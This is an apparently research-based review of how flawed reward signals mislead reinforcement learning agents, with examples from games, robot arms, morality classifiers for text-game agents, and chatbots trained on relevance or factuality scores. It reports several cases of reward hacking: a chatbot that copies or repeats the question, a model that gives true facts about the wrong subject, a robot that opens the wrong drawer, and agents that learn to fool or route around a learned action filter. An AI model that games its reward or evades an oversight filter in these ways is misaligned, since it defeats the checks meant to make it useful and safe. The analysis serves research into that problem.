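Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, had found a similar asymmetry in robotics. They trained a robot arm to reach a point in space and flipped some of the rewards at random. The arm learned the task even when a very large share of its successes went unrewarded, but its performance fell sharply as the share of rewarded failures rose. Lin and colleagues explain that an agent can still learn from the successes that are rewarded, whereas rewarding a failure encourages it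 to return to the wrong place.

When failures outnumber successes, however, the same error rate produces more undeserved rewards than missed ones. Suppose the arm is at its target in 100 of 10,000 steps. Flipping 10% of the successes removes 10 rewards and leaves 90. Flipping 10% of the failures adds 990 undeserved rewards to the 100 deserved ones. The comparison in Montezuma's Revenge has the same imbalance, because a game has far more irrelevant states than subgoals. Both experiments reflect real conditions, since failures outnumber successes early in training, but neither measures the harm done by a single error of each kind.

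Lin and colleagues' explanation also does not fully fit their experiment. Random flips do not reward one wrong place more than another, and reaching the target still earns the most reward on average. The flips may have harmed learning mainly by adding noise that obscured the correct rewards. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, particular states gave undeserved rewards, so an agent could learn to visit them.

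### The argument from pessimism

Huang and colleagues support their experiments with a theoretical argument. They treat the language reward as an estimate h(s) of a state's true value V*(s), which is the discounted reward that the best policy would still collect from that state. An estimate is pessimistic, in the sense they need, if every state s satisfies

max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ · (average of h(s′)) ] ≥ h(s)

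where s′ is the next state. The estimate for a state may not exceed what the best next action would justify, given the estimates for the states that follow.

Earlier work by Cheng and colleagues on heuristic-guided reinforcement learning gives an upper bound on how far the guidance can mislead the agent. The bound is the sum of two terms, one that grows when the heuristic h is too low along the best route and one that grows when h is too high in the states the agent visits. When h is pessimistic, the second term is never positive. A false positive can make it positive, and the error may compound because an agent attracted to overvalued states visits them more often.

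The feedback loop is plausible, but the conclusion that false negatives are safe does not follow. In a corridor where state A leads to B and B leads to an exit with a reward of 1, the true values at γ = 0.9 are 0.9 for A and 1 for B. If the reward model correctly gives A 0.9 but wrongly gives B 0, the best action from A justifies a value of only 0.9 × 0 = 0. This is less than the 0.9 given to A, so the condition fails even though the model has not overestimated either state. The condition can therefore fail when a model misses only some progress, although it holds when the model misses all of it.

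Very sparse rewards cause another problem, because under this definition even correct rewards can be overestimates. If the game gives a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing before, with a discount factor of 0.99, a state 300 steps from the goal has a true value of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. A reward model that correctly gives 1 for completing an instruction there overestimates the state's value twentyfold. The paper's proof shows only that better-matching behaviour goes with higher true value. This gives the order of the values, which isn't enough to establish a condition on the size of h.

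The argument also assumes that every instruction names a step that every successful route must include, but the agent that jumped to the rope in room A2 is a counterexample. Finally, the theorem treats the harm from false positives as unbounded. If a score never exceeds 1 and the agent discounts later rewards, however, the term for overestimates has a very loose upper limit of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem that false positives did more harm in these games. When the policy is a language model, false positives are not always the worse error.

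### BiMI: a threshold and a discount

Huang and colleagues designed a replacement reward, BiMI (Binary Mutual Information), to reduce false positives while accepting some more false negatives. It changes the cosine reward in two ways.

BiMI's first change is to give the reward once, when the similarity p(l | τ) reaches a threshold q̂, instead of rewarding similarity at every step. It then moves the pointer to the next instruction. Huang and colleagues set q̂ from a calibration set of correct pairs, so that at least 90% of correct pairs should pass. Their pseudocode appears to take the 90th percentile of the scores, which would let only about 10% pass. But the models accepted 95% to 98% of correct test pairs, which fits the description in the text.

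This calibration uses only correct pairs, so it limits false negatives but can't guarantee that few incorrect pairs pass. If footage of the blue pill matches "take the red pill" as closely as most correct footage matches its instruction, the agent will get the reward. It can collect that reward only once, but the pointer then moves on, and the agent loses its incentive to take the red pill.

The second change is a discount for signals that fire often:

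r = max( 1[p(l | τ) ≥ q̂] − p(l), 0 )

The bracketed term is 1 if the similarity reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. The discount p(l) is the instruction's share of all threshold crossings during the previous round of training. If "climb the ladder" accounts for 40% of the crossings, its reward is 0.6, compared with 0.98 for an instruction that accounts for 2%. The shares add up to 1, so the average discount across the 97 instructions for Montezuma's Revenge is about 1%. The discount matters only when a few instructions produce most of the crossings.

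| Agent | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixl2R, threshold only | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Pixl2R, BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 7.95 |
| Pixl2R, BiMI and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM-, threshold only | 0.151 | 29.7 | 11.1 |
| ELLM-, BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.42 |
| ELLM-, BiMI and DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

BiMI raised Pixl2R's scores by an average of 67% and ELLM-'s by 22%. In Montezuma's Revenge, the rewards now clustered at important places, and the agent earned very little for falling off cliffs. Combining BiMI with DEIR in that game raised scores by more than 50% over DEIR alone, which scored 0.174. Huang and colleagues suggest that BiMI's rarer rewards act as fixed points, and that DEIR's novelty bonus leads the agent from one to the next.

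In Crafter, the discount made both systems perform worse than their original versions. A player has to drink water repeatedly to survive, so the reward for drinking is often triggered correctly. The discount depends only on frequency, so it can't distinguish a necessary repeated action from a repeated false alarm.

The average gains are also measured against the faulty reward models. Adding BiMI to DEIR barely improved the score in Minigrid, where DEIR alone scored 55.5. In Crafter, every agent with a language reward scored below plain PPO's 16.8. Montezuma's Revenge was the only game where the repaired language reward added much to an agent that already explored well.

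Lin and colleagues had gone further by giving a positive reward only if the camera image matched the goal image exactly. This rules out false positives, but exact matches almost never happen by chance. To get positive examples, they relabelled past attempts, treating the image the robot had reached as the goal. On a task of pushing a rope into shape, only this method and a reward based on the rope's true position worked reasonably well. Agents rewarded for cosine similarity between learned image vectors found states that scored highly without reaching the goal.

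### Robots and the wrong drawer

Recent robotics work uses newer vision-language models that can answer questions about a video, but these models still produce false positives. *VLAW* (2026) found that a model asked whether a robot had succeeded answered yes too readily. Counting an attempt as a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced the false positives in a sample of 40 hand-labelled attempts. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) instead rewords the instruction given to the reward model, using 3 to 10 demonstrations, to reduce false positives while keeping the correct rewards.

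Another approach is to train the reward model on failures. Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) created failed examples from them. It either replaced a video's instruction with one the robot had not carried out, or kept the instruction and cut the video short. These examples address the same weaknesses as the altered pairs in the game study. When the smaller RoboReward model was trained without them, its average error on a five-point scale rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

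Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot arm with three sources of reward. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Reward | Place toy monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Human judge | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained on robot data, had an average error of 0.91 on the benchmark, compared with 0.67 for RoboReward 8B. In simulation, too, more accurate reward models produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. A learned reward for partial progress also worked better in the simulations than a learned reward for success alone, which is a reason not to treat BiMI's yes-or-no reward as a general rule.

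A reward model that is accurate on average can still make an error that training will amplify. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used Robometer, a vision-language reward model, to train a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Successes rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but failures in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the simulator rewarded the robot for completing the task, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

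Before training, Robometer scored a random success higher than a random failure 85% of the time. When the failure was a wrong-drawer attempt, it did so only 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Such attempts were a minority of the failures, so they had little effect on the overall figure, which made Robometer seem accurate.

Successes scored 0.64 on average and wrong-drawer failures 0.61. The average across all attempts was only 0.32 because the robot usually achieved very little. Under the exp(r/β) rule for training with a KL penalty, outcomes that score above average become more common, at least while the training pressure is weak. Successes and wrong-drawer failures therefore both became more common, while low-scoring attempts became rarer. RoboReward 8B, the most accurate model on Lee and colleagues' benchmark, gave successes and wrong-drawer failures the same average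 score of 0.95, and training on it raised wrong-drawer failures by 11.6 points.

Luo and colleagues used the same reasoning to make predictions before training on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. The policy chose between the two cubes by position, so they compared the average scores for stacking each cube. They predicted that training would favour the decoy in one of three arrangements. In that arrangement, training raised the share of attempts that stacked the decoy from 20% to 69%. In the other two, the share fell from 18% to 0%.

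The drawer error carried over to a real robot, which opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before training and 24.2% after training with Robometer in simulation. To correct the error, Luo and colleagues rendered the frames again after each simulated attempt, with every object that the instruction didn't name back in its starting position, and had Robometer score the new frames. An attempt that had opened only the upper drawer then looked like one that had achieved nothing, and the average score for wrong-drawer failures fell to 0.19. Policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials on the real robot, with about the same success rate as before the change. The method needs no human labels, but it needs a simulator in which the objects can be put back.

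## Text-game agents steered by a classifier of harmful actions

An alignment score can also measure agreement with moral norms. Several research groups have trained classifiers to recognise harmful actions in text adventures, where an agent reads a description of a scene and types or picks its next action. Most of these systems use policy shaping, which changes the probabilities of the agent's actions directly and leaves the game's reward unchanged.

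### Games that reward harm

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) labelled the harmful and helpful actions in 25 text adventures from the 1980s game company Infocom. A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and marking the relevant lines. Each harmful action has a degree from 1 to 3, such as 1 for lying, 2 for theft and 3 for murder. An agent's immorality score is the sum of the degrees of its harmful actions towards others in an episode.

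The games' own rewards are a poor guide to moral behaviour. One game rewards the player for killing a lizard in a gruesome way. In walkthroughs written by expert players, 17.2% of rewarded actions are immoral.

### The thresholded penalty

At each turn, the agent chooses an action as follows:

1. A language model proposes a set of actions for the scene.
2. The agent estimates the value Q of each action, which is the discounted reward it can expect to collect from then on.
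3. A classifier scores how immoral each action is.
4. A program subtracts a fixed penalty from the value of every action that scores above a threshold.
5. The agent samples an action, with higher adjusted values giving higher probabilities.

The adjusted value is

Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − κ · 1[f(a) > τ]

where c is the recent text of the game, a is the action, f(a) is the classifier's score and τ is the threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues set the penalty κ to 10, which is large enough to act almost as a ban.

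The classifier is a language model fine-tuned on short descriptions of everyday behaviour that people had judged acceptable or wrong. Its only input is the word "I" followed by the action, as in "I take the lamp." It was right 63.4% of the time on a hard test set of such descriptions. Among actions proposed in the games, it gave a random immoral action a higher score than a random other action 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

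The researchers chose a threshold of 0.39, at which the classifier wrongly flags 10% of harmless actions. Most of its flags can still be false alarms, because harmless actions far outnumber harmful ones. Lin and colleagues' robot experiment had a similar imbalance, with failures outnumbering successes.

### A choice between three actions

*Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) describes a scene from another text game in which the villain, Renfrew, turns his rifle from the player to the player's ally. The player can shoot Renfrew, grab the rifle or kick his legs from under him. One of the game's goals is to eliminate Renfrew, so an agent trained only on the game's rewards will tend to shoot him.

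The values and scores below are invented. The threshold is 0.39 and the penalty is 10.

| Action | Value | Classifier score | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot him | 8 | 0.85 | −2 |
| Grab the rifle | 6 | 0.25 | 6 |
| Kick his legs away | 5 | 0.30 | 5 |

The penalty lowers the agent's probability of shooting from 84% to about 0.02%, and grabbing the rifle becomes the most likely choice, at 73%.

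When the classifier misses a harmful action, the agent is as likely to take it as it was without steering. If the classifier scores shooting at 0.35 instead of 0.85, the agent still shoots 84% of the time.

A false alarm can push the agent towards a worse action. Out of context, "I grab the rifle from him" could describe a robbery. If the classifier gives it 0.45, its adjusted value drops to −4 and the agent almost always kicks Renfrew instead. The score is off by only 0.2, but that error changes the value by 10 because it moves the score across the threshold.

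### The learned classifier and the oracle

To measure the effect of such errors, Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the classifier with an oracle with access to the games' own labels. They also tested reward shaping, in which the agent loses 0.5 of its reward whenever it takes an action judged immoral. Completion is the percentage of available points the agent earned.

| Correction | Immorality | Completion |
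|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Penalty, learned classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Penalty in proportion to the classifier's score | 2.42 | 3.08% |
| Penalty, oracle | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Reward shaping, learned classifier | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Reward shaping, oracle | 1.26 | 3.64% |

The learned classifier reduced immorality by 39%, and the oracle, which used correct labels, reduced it by 96%. Classifier error therefore left 1.77 points of immorality that the same penalty could have prevented. Removing the threshold made the agent more harmful and less successful, which Hendrycks and colleagues attribute to noise in the classifier's scores.

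Even with correct labels from the oracle, reward shaping left an immorality score of 1.26. The 0.5 deducted for a harmful action can be smaller than the reward the game gives for it. The agent also has to take a harmful action before it can learn from the deduction, whereas the penalty on values discourages the action from the start.

False alarms seem to have barely reduced completion, which fell only from 3.68% to 3.64%, but no agent got far enough for this to be a strong test. The expert walkthroughs earn every point with an average immorality score of 14.12, even though they contain few unnecessary harmful actions, so an agent that never did harm would probably be unable to finish many of the games, even with a perfect classifier.

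The published results are mostly totals and error rates, so the effects of individual mistakes must largely be inferred. In the game *Cutthroats*, the learned classifier raised immorality from 1.76 to 2.39 and lowered completion from 3.94% to 3.18%. The oracle cut immorality to zero and raised completion to 4.01%. A mixture of missed harms and false alarms could explain the classifier's results. But Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, reran both agents and found slightly less harm with the classifier in that game, so the original increase may have been chance.

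### Judging an action without its context

In the formula for the adjusted value, Q depends on the context c but the classifier's score f does not. "I take the lamp" therefore gets the same score in the agent's own house as in a shop. Depending on whether that score is below or above the threshold, the classifier either misses the theft in the shop or blocks a harmless action at home.

Ammanabrolu and colleagues used a much larger model of moral judgement, with 11 billion parameters, and gave it the scene as well as the action. Before the agent began to learn the games, they used this model's judgements to give harmful examples less weight when training the language model that proposed actions, so that it would suggest fewer harmful actions.

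Their agent, GALAD, had a harm score of 1.26 and a completion rate of 3.76%, compared with 1.48 and 3.39% for Hendrycks and colleagues' method. These harm scores ignore severity, so they are not comparable with those in the table above. The result is consistent with a benefit from context, but GALAD also had a larger moral model and more training data, and it applied its judgements at a different stage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context. Adding an oracle penalty reduced GALAD's harm score to 0.45.

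The oracle's labels also ignore context, so breaking into a house counts as bad whatever the reason. Ammanabrolu and colleagues showed crowd workers 210 labelled scenes, each with the 15 preceding turns, and the workers agreed with the good-or-bad label only 67% of the time. An oracle in these experiments therefore matches the labels perfectly, but not always people's judgements. Some of the learned classifier's apparent errors may be cases where people would dispute the label.

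### Steering a finished agent

MACHIAVELLI, released by Pan and colleagues in 2023, is a larger benchmark of 134 text games where players choose from a list of actions. Its labels cover power-seeking and violations such as deception, killing and manipulation. Pan and colleagues trained an agent with a thresholded penalty like the one in Jiminy Cricket. According to Swoboda and Lauwaert, this agent behaved better than an ordinary agent in ten categories of violation and worse in three: deception, betrayal and trespassing. They suggest that the classifier's training data did not clearly mark white lies as wrong, but they could not check this because they lacked access to the necessary data.

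Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, applied the correction only after training. They trained agents to earn points in ten of the games, and trained a separate classifier for each kind of harm. When a finished agent faces a choice, their method blends two sets of probabilities:

π(a) = (1 − α) · P_agent(a) + α · P_classifier(a)

P_classifier assigns higher probability to actions that look less harmful, and its weight α is between 0 and 1. Developers can change α or target another kind of harm without retraining the agent.

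This formula has no threshold, and it can't ban an action unless α is 1. At α = 0.5, every action keeps at least half of its original probability. If the agent gives shooting Renfrew a probability of 84% and the classifier's distribution gives it 4%, the blend gives it 44%.

The classifiers had an average accuracy of 88.8% and recognised 89.6% of harmful actions, but they produced many false alarms. The killing classifier caught 94% of killings, but its F1 score, which combines the share of killings caught with the share of flags that were correct, was only 0.203. These figures imply that about 11% of the actions it flagged were killings. Mujtaba and colleagues accept the false alarms because a missed harm can lead to a violation, while a false alarm tends to make the agent more cautious.

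The table shows points as a percentage of those available. Violations are scaled so that an agent choosing at random scores 100. Each blended or oracle agent avoids one kind of harm, and the figures are averages over those agents.

| Agent | Points | All violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162.1 |
| Thresholded penalty during training | 27.7 | 105.7 |
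| Blend, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106.0 |
| Blend, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100.1 |
| Blend, α = 1 | 11.9 | 94.7 |
| Oracle | 13.1 | 82.3 |

At α = 0.5, the blend reduced violations by 62 points, but the agent lost almost half of its game points. With the classifier in full control, the agent earned no more than an agent choosing at random. The penalty during training gave a better trade-off, with about as many violations as the blend at α = 0.2 but 44% more game points. It also reduced both deception and trespassing in these ten games, unlike in the 2023 results.

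The gap between the learned classifiers and the oracle is clearer in the scores for the specific harm an agent had to avoid. At α = 1, agents steered away from deception by a learned classifier scored 64.6 for deception, compared with 33.8 for agents steered by the oracle. For unfairness, the scores were 89.9 and 22.6, the widest gap among the ten kinds of violation. The unfairness classifier was also the least accurate, at 67%.

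Mujtaba and colleagues also ran the method in reverse, steering agents towards harm. At α = 0.2, these agents earned 19.3 points and scored 107.8 for violations, while agents steered away from harm earned 19.2 points and scored 106.0. The original agent scored 162.1 for violations, so most of the improvement at this setting can't have come from the classifiers' judgements. Blending probably made the agents play more randomly, so they earned fewer points and committed fewer of the violations that went with earning them. The direction mattered much more at α = 0.8, where agents scored 70.6 for deception when steered away from it and 158.8 when steered towards it.

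### What a policy can learn from the correction

An agent that trains with a penalty can look for other ways to earn points. This may explain why the penalty lowered scores so little in MACHIAVELLI, whereas blending put already trained agents in scenes they had not learned to handle. But an agent that adapts to a classifier can also learn to fool it. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) mentions an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter on its actions. In Jiminy Cricket, an agent could in principle come to prefer "take the jewels" if only "steal the jewels" crossed the classifier's threshold.

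Whether a policy adapts to blocked actions depends on the learning algorithm. Langlois and Everitt tested a method that searches directly for the policy with the highest total reward. A supervisor simulated the agent, and if the agent exploited a flaw in the task during the simulation, the supervisor stopped it from exploiting that flaw in the real task. The method found a policy that behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task.

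Q-learning, the type of algorithm behind the text-game agents, instead learned to exploit the flaw in both places, and the supervisor kept stopping it. Its update values each situation by the best next action, even if a filter would block that action. Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning therefore converges to the policy that would be best without any blocking. However, the proof requires the agent to keep trying every action, which a penalty as large as the one in Jiminy Cricket almost prevents.

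When the correction is applied only after training, the policy can't learn to evade the classifier or to compensate for its false alarms. A harmless action that the classifier misjudges therefore stays less likely every time the agent reaches that scene.

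## Chatbots trained with relevance as the whole reward, or with none

Unlike most of the game agents, a chatbot usually has no other reward that could outweigh a mistaken score. Kim and Seo rewarded a chatbot only for relevance, and it often repeated the question instead of answering it. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) rewarded a chatbot for true and detailed claims but not for relevance, and it gave correct facts about the wrong subject.

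### A relevance test for reward models

Kim and Seo first tested preference-trained reward models from 2023. Many developers assumed that such models captured relevance along with everything else people prefer. The test, SynRel (Synthetic Relevance), has 530 questions of the form "Please tell me about {entity}", each about an obscure entity and paired with two answers. The right answer is a short, true statement of the form "{entity} is {property}", and the wrong one is a long text that GPT-3.5 wrote about a different entity.

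The table shows how often each scorer chose the better answer. Anthropic-HH is a collection of answer pairs that people ranked for the AI company Anthropic.

| Scorer | Anthropic-HH | SynRel |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| OASST-RM | 67.6% | 52.6% |
| SteamSHP-XL | 68.5% | 58.9% |
| LLaMA2-7B-RM | 69.6% | 45.1% |
| UltraRM-13B | 70.8% | 59.8% |
| Contriever | 54.0% | 100% |

The first four scorers are preference-trained reward models, and they did little better than guessing on SynRel. Contriever, a retrieval model that ranks documents by how well they match a query, got every pair right with less than a hundredth of UltraRM's parameters.

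SynRel can't show that the reward models failed to detect relevance, because the wrong answer was always the long one. A model that detected relevance but gave more weight to length would also fail. Contriever could have got its perfect score just by matching names, because the right answer always contained the name in the question and the wrong answer was about something else.

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, later tested whether retrievers recognise an answer or only a matching name. One question was who publishes the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. One text repeats the title three times and mentions only that the game got mixed reviews. Another names the publisher, Ubisoft, among unrelated sentences about a Nigerian town. Contriever preferred the text with the answer in only one of 250 such pairs. The unrelated sentences make this a harsh test,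 but even when two texts differed only in whether the opening sentence contained the answer, Contriever tended to score the text without it higher.

Newer reward models are much better at recognising off-topic answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models could pick the one on-topic answer out of four. The leading models succeeded 80.5% to 98.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. These results are not directly comparable with SynRel's, because the test did not set relevance against length.

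### Training on relevance alone

Kim and Seo then used Contriever as the reward model. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on the preferred answers in Anthropic-HH, and trained it further with PPO. For a question x and an answer ŷ, the reward was

r_x = M(x) · M(ŷ)

where M is Contriever, which turns a text into a vector. Unlike the cosine similarity used in the games, this product also depends on the lengths of the vectors.

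The table compares this reward with two of the preference-trained reward models. GPT-4 judged each chatbot's answers to 80 questions against the pre-PPO chatbot's answers, and a tie counted as half a win. A separate search model measured relevance.

| Reward used in PPO | Win rate | Relevance | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | 50.0% | 4.94 | 173 |
| OASST-RM | 61.3% | 6.49 | 174 |
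| UltraRM-13B | 73.8% | 6.34 | 227 |
| Contriever | 20.0% | 8.06 | 69 |

The chatbot trained on Contriever's score gave the most relevant answers and by far the least useful ones. About 40% of its answers were copies of the question, despite the KL penalty. Checking relevance with a second model would not have revealed the problem, because the separate search model also gave this chatbot the highest score.

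Contriever's training explains much of this behaviour. It learned to match passages from the same document and separate those from different documents. Its training included no questions paired with answers, so nothing taught it that a good answer should differ from the question. Fayyaz and colleagues found that retrievers favour exact word matches, short texts and repeated names. A copied question is short and matches every word, which fits the chatbot's behaviour.

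A much simpler measure would have detected the copying. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), which corrects reward models for superficial preferences, measures the share of an answer's words that also occur in the question, which is 100% when the answer is a copy of the question.

### A length bonus and a repetition penalty

Kim and Seo first tried to correct the short answers with a length bonus, multiplying the relevance score by

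LI(ŷ) = number of words in ŷ / 100

This helped somewhat, but the chatbot began to repeat itself. They point out that the best way to raise the new reward was to repeat the question over and over. They therefore added a repetition penalty:

RP(ŷ) = number of distinct trigrams in ŷ / number of trigrams in ŷ

A trigram is a sequence of three consecutive words. An answer that never repeats one gets a factor of 1, and a repetitive answer gets a factor close to 0.

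Suppose a question has ten different words, and a response that only repeats the question scores 0.9 for relevance, however many times it repeats it. Suppose also that a real answer of 200 words scores 0.5, and that 95% of its trigrams are distinct.

| Answer | Relevance only | With length bonus | With bonus and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of the question | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Twenty copies | 0.90 | 1.80 | 0.09 |
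| Real answer | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

A single copy scores higher than the real answer when only relevance counts. With the length bonus, twenty copies score highest, and with the penalty, the real answer scores highest by a wide margin.

The penalty works so well here because it divides by nearly the same number of words that the bonus multiplies by. Their product is therefore about one hundredth of the number of distinct trigrams. Repeating a sentence adds almost nothing to that number, but any new text increases it, so the policy can still gain by rambling as long as the relevance score falls more slowly than the answer grows.

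*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar series of failures in a model trained to write critiques like those written by people. When the reward measured only how many of the human points the model covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. The researchers then switched to a measure that also penalised critiques without a human match. After long training, the model began to repeat identical critiques, so the researchers instructed the judge, which compared the model's critiques with the human ones, to check for repetition first.

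### Separate rewards for open and closed questions

A length bonus makes little sense for a question such as "How many movies are in the Fast and Furious franchise?" Kim and Seo therefore had GPT-4 sort the questions into two types. Open-ended questions allow many different answers, while closed-ended questions require a consistent or constrained one. The final reward, Regularized Relevance Reward or R³, treats them differently:

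R³ = r_x · LI(ŷ) · RP(ŷ) for open-ended questions

R³ = F(r_y) · RP(ŷ) for closed-ended questions

Here r_y = M(y) · M(ŷ) compares the chatbot's answer with a reference answer y, and F rescales the result to the range of the length bonus. The reward for closed-ended questions is thus an alignment score, and copying the question no longer earns a high reward unless the reference resembles the question.

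GPT-4 sometimes sorts questions wrongly. Kim and Seo checked 100 of its decisions and agreed with about 83%. It labelled "How do you heal cuticles?" closed-ended and a question about getting a full night's sleep open-ended, although both ask for practical advice.

Even so, the distinction was useful. When a user asked for three antonyms of "laureating", the chatbot trained with R³ gave three. A chatbot trained with the open-ended reward for every question gave a much longer list, including "honoring" and "praising", which are closer to synonyms.

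### What R³ achieved

R³ roughly matched UltraRM, the best preference-trained reward model, without using any preference data. On the 80 questions, the chatbot trained with R³ had a win rate of 76.9%, compared with 73.8% for the one trained with UltraRM, a difference of about two and a half questions. UltraRM did better on AlpacaEval, a larger set of 805 instructions, with 28.0% against 23.4%.

Kim and Seo also removed parts of the reward to measure their effects, using a different starting model. In the table, the win rate is from AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares each answer with one from an older OpenAI model. GPT-4 also judged which sentences were relevant. SuperNI measures word overlap with reference answers on tasks with specific instructions. FactScore is the percentage of an answer's factual claims that a checker could support.

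| Reward used in PPO | Win rate | Relevant sentences | SuperNI | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | 23.2% | 88.2% | 34.9 | 38.4 |
| UltraRM-13B | 34.1% | 85.1% | 28.8 | 33.6 |
| R³ | 37.2% | 86.4% | 34.9 | 36.8 |
| R³, random question types | 34.8% | 82.6% | 28.4 | 36.7 |
| R³, all questions open-ended | 41.5% | 84.8% | 22.6 | 33.3 |
| Length and repetition only | 41.6% | 81.3% | 13.1 | 32.4 |
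| Length only | 24.1% | 64.5% | 7.4 | 33.9 |

The highest win rate came from a reward that ignored relevance and favoured long, non-repetitive answers. The win rate is therefore not evidence that relevance made R³ better, and it suggests that GPT-4 also favoured long answers. The evidence for the relevance terms comes from the other measures. Removing the terms led to more irrelevant sentences, much worse instruction-following and more unsupported claims.

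R³ was less successful at preserving instruction-following in other models. When Kim and Seo applied it to Vicuna-13B, a stronger chatbot, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 80.2% to 85.1%, but the SuperNI score fell from 36.0 to 17.4. The chatbots in these experiments were small even by the standards of 2024, so the exact scores are weak evidence about current systems.

### True facts about the wrong subject

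Kim and Seo acknowledge that R³ can't check whether an answer is true. Chen and colleagues, at Meta, set out to reward truth after finding that two models trained to reason at length before answering made more false claims than similar models without that training. For instance, 44.7% of DeepSeek-R1's factual claims were correct, compared with 55.0% of DeepSeek-V3's.

Chen and colleagues scored answers with VeriScore, in which a language model splits an answer into separate factual claims, a search engine looks for evidence on each, and a language model checks whether the evidence supports the claim. The original program took about two minutes per answer. They reduced this to less than five seconds, which made it fast enough to use during training.

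VeriScore checks whether each claim is true but not whether it answers the question. Chen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model replies to every question with the same accurate Wikipedia article and scores very well.

A milder version occurred in their early experiments. When they asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model replied that Wildes was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were "not readily available". It then listed many correct facts about immigration law. VeriScore's assessment of those facts was accurate, but its score was a false positive when used to reward answering the question.

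Changing the subject also makes it easier for the model to be accurate, because it can write about whatever it knows best instead of having to state facts about one little-known lawyer. This incentive would remain even if the fact-checker were perfect.

### The three-part reward

Chen and colleagues' published reward combines truth, detail and relevance:

R = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · 1[answer beats reference]

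T is the number of factual claims in the answer, and F is the number that VeriScore rates as supported. The last term is 1 if a language-model judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

The 1 added to T prevents division by zero, but it also favours longer answers. An answer whose only claim is true scores 1/2, while one with 40 claims, all true, scores 40/41, or about 0.98. Chen and colleagues warn that a reward for precision, the share of claims that are true, can teach a model to give very short answers. The added 1 may be one reason this did not happen in their published comparison, where training on the first term alone increased the number of true claims.

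Suppose one answer to the question about Wildes makes 40 claims, all true but about immigration law rather than Wildes. Another makes 10 claims about Wildes, 8 of them true. The table shows their rewards without the relevance term. The last column shows how large μ must be for the on-topic answer to earn the higher reward, if the judge prefers it to the reference and rejects the off-topic one.

| λ | 40 of 40, off topic | 8 of 10, on topic | μ must exceed |
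|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.976 | 0.727 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 1.013 | 0.749 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 1.347 | 0.947 | 0.40 |

Without the relevance term, the off-topic answer gets the higher reward at any λ of zero or more because it is more accurate and more detailed, and raising λ widens the gap.

Chen and colleagues set μ to 0.1, which is too small to reverse the order in any of these rows but can reverse it when the first terms are closer. If an off-topic answer has 33 true claims out of 40 and an on-topic answer has 30 out of 40, their first terms differ by only 0.07. Answers that a policy samples for the same question will often be about this close. A small relevance term may therefore stop the policy from gradually drifting off topic, even though the extreme answer would still get a higher reward.

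### Results with and without the relevance term

Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with the version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o judged that the trained model's answer followed the user's instructions better than the original model's answer.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | True claims per answer | Win rate |
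|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model trained with the reward for precision and detail gave the most accurate answers but had the lowest win rate. It made more claims, and its precision still went up. Chen and colleagues examined the answers and found that the model had added general statements that were true but less relevant to the question.

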